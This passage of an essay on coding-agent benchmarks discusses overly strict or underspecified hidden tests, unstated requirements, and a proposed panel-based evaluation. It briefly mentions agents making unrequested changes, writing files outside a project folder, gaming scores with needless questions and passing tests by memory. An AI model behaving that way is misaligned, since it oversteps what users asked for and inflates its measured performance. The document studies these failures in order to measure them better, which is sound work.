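| --- | --- | --- |
| A request that costs 0 tokens | All six allowed it | Reject it as invalid |
| A request that costs −1 tokens | Five allowed it, and four let the balance rise above the maximum | Reject it as invalid |
| A request that costs 10 when the maximum is 5 | Five told the client when to try again | Say that it can never succeed |

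Under the majority rule, the specification would be at fault in all three cases if each agent counted as a separate model. But a balance capped at 5 tokens can never cover a request that needs 10, so any retry time is false whatever policy the instructors had in mind, and a careful reader can work that out from the specification. Subtracting −1 tokens adds one, so a client could raise its own allowance and disadvantage everyone else. Only the request for zero tokens is open to honest disagreement, since some services allow such requests. In that case, the instructors were applying an unwritten policy.

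The slides conclude that "agreement did not define correctness", and recommend that the agent list such cases before coding and that a person approve the ones that will affect other programs. One function and six agents are too few to estimate a failure rate, but one counterexample shows that five matching answers can all be wrong.

### Tests that demand too much

The opposite error is a test that rejects good code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's request and hidden tests and judge whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. It counted a task as overspecified only if both models answered no.

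In one Django task, a form for entering dates crashed if someone typed an enormous year. The issue's only stated requirement was that the form stop crashing, but the hidden test required it to return exactly "0-0-0". The form already returned other invalid dates as the visitor typed them, so an agent that followed this convention would fix the crash but fail the test.

In November 2026, the judges flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

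Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 solutions that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test makes it easier to pass, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. The gap between the two rates is better evidence than the 61% alone that many of the flagged tests had rejected good code.

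If every solution that passed the looser tests counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound, because a looser test can also let wrong code through. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests and was one of the judges, so the editing and judging were not independent.

On tasks with known answers, the two judges flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those that looked fine. But the judges couldn't see the repository, so some of the tests they flagged may be fair because they check a project habit that any agent could have found in a neighbouring file. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, counting overly strict tests, weak tests and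 misleading requests. OpenAI gave its investigating agents the repository so that they could check whether nearby code filled the gaps in a request.

Aggarwal and Hu used almost the reverse of the majority rule. They told the judges to flag a test if it would fail one reasonable alternative, even if most developers would choose what the test requires. The judges flagged four tasks that had looked fine, for details such as the order of a list without duplicates. Nearly all the top submissions pass these tasks, so the agents seem to follow the same conventions as the tests on those details. Whether the tests are fair depends on whether a different order would have been reasonable, and neither method involves asking the people who would use the list.

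Names are a clearer case. A task in SWE-bench Pro requires a new function called `get_best_parsable_locale`, and an agent that writes a correct function under another name fails. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) recommends telling the agent the function's name, its file and how other code will call it, but not how it should work. When the study disclosed only the names that the hidden tests and the solution share, an average of 1.2 per task, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of 131 tasks. It solved 70.2% to 72.5% when given more names, up to an average of 17.2 per task. With one run per task, that difference could be due to chance.

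A wrong name can also be the agent's mistake rather than a flaw in the test. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents extend a program in stages. Of the names missing from the agents' code, 44.1% appeared in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% in an earlier one.

### Should a benchmark leave out the obvious?

When a hidden test and a request don't match, maintainers often add the missing requirement to the request. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about a third of the benchmark. Of these, 57% had this kind of mismatch. One task asked agents to optimise a database query, and its hidden test required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical. The repaired instructions include this requirement, which is fairer to the agents, but the task can no longer show whether an agent would leave the database unchanged without being told.

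In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Gabor argues that repairs like this remove something worth measuring. Gabor had GPT-5 mini write a small version of Git, the program that records a project's history. The result could record and overwrite files outside the project's folder, which is dangerous. The instructions didn't forbid this, so a test for it would be too strict by the usual standards of a benchmark audit. But if the instructions list every edge case, the benchmark measures only how well an agent follows instructions, and a useful agent has to think of edge cases itself.

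Gabor encourages benchmark makers to leave out requirements that would be obvious to a human developer and see which ones agents miss. GPT-5.2-Codex did better than GPT-5 mini on average, but its program still allowed changes outside the folder in 75% of runs. The number of runs was small.

*Relic* (2026) takes the opposite position, that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a request asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, a benchmark may test it on a JSON file the agent has never seen, but may not require it to read YAML too. That seems right for YAML, because nobody could infer it from the request. The position is less convincing for a requirement not to overwrite other people's files, since hardly any client would think to state it.

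A benchmark can give both sides most of what they want by reporting two scores. One covers stated requirements and is the fairer basis for ranking models. The other covers unstated requirements that people outside the project judged obvious before any model attempted the task. Gabor's argument depends on that outside judgment, because a requirement can look obvious only to the person who wrote the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) similarly treats the original issue and an expanded specification as different conditions for solving a problem, and asks benchmark makers to report when and how they added requirements.

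### A proposal for a sounder evaluation

No published benchmark seems to test conventions in this way, so this is a proposal with debatable details. It examines people's expectations first, then models.

A panel would read the request and look through the project without seeing the tests or the reference solution. OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged task, but they saw both before judging, which can make a hidden requirement look more obvious than it was. Panel members would first write down what they expect, then see what an agent might do and say whether they would object if they found out about it later. The panel should include people who would use the software. For the quote calculator, that means shop staff, at least one of whom should use a screen reader.

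The size of a panel limits what its agreement can show. If 55% of all users would agree on a default, five reviewers would still be unanimous about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With 20 reviewers, the chance of unanimity is that low only if 86% of users or fewer would agree. Ruling out agreement below 99% by the same standard would take a unanimous panel of about 300. Panels of 20 can therefore separate clear conventions from disputed ones, but they can't show that a particular default is safe enough to apply silently. Researchers could get closer to showing this by pooling the answers for many similar conventions.

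A panel also can't settle legal questions. Twenty shop managers might all expect a rounding rule that their tax authority forbids, so someone should check each default against the relevant law or standard separately.

The tasks would come in pairs that differ in one respect:

| What changes | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop's country | American site: 03/04/2026 is 4 March | British site: it is 3 April |
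| The checkout's rounding | Half a cent of tax goes up: 24.85 becomes 27.34 | Half a cent of tax goes down: 24.85 becomes 27.33 |
| One line in the request | No line about order: 12.40 + 3 × 4.15 comes to 27.34 with tax | "Work strictly from left to right": 70.30 |
| The discount rule | In the checkout code: the agent uses it without asking | Nowhere: the agent asks, or leaves the setting empty |

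An agent would earn the point only if it got both versions of a pair right. One that always assumes American dates would get nothing, whereas it would get half marks if the versions counted separately. In the third pair, the user explicitly rejects a convention, to catch agents that apply it anyway. The fourth rewards an agent for asking when the answer is private and for not asking when it is in the code.

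The tests need to be checked against more than one reference solution. *TestPrism* (2026) found, on 300 tasks, that agent-written tests that worked with one reference solution often failed with other implementations. Several programmers could each build the calculator from the same request, and the makers would then have to remove any test that rejects a program the panel accepts. The makers should also write new tasks, because an agent that passes an old public test may only remember the answer.

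Needless questions should lower the score, or an agent could do well by asking about everything. A question would count as needless if the panel agreed on the answer or the project contained it. The penalty could be the user's time, such as the three minutes per question in the cost formula for the quote calculator. Twenty needless questions would then lower the score as much as one mistake that takes an hour to fix.

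Unwanted additions are harder to score. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this outside coding, in 201 tasks with tools such as email. It compares every change an agent makes with a list of changes that the task authorised, without using an AI judge. The same method would easily catch an unrequested button that emails quotes. But nobody could list in advance every file that a sensible programmer might edit, so people would have to review changes that aren't on the list.

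*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs, does not penalise extra fixes, partly because people can rank or filter what an agent finds. This makes sense when the job is to look for bugs. But a manager who asked for a calculator didn't ask for a list of possible changes, and would have to notice the additions before anyone could filter them.

Researchers should report a separate score for each of the four meanings of "right". If they added the scores together, correct arithmetic could make up for a button that a blind employee can't press. They would also have to repeat the panels and the legal checks from time to time, because the right answers change, as they did when Japan introduced its new invoice rules.
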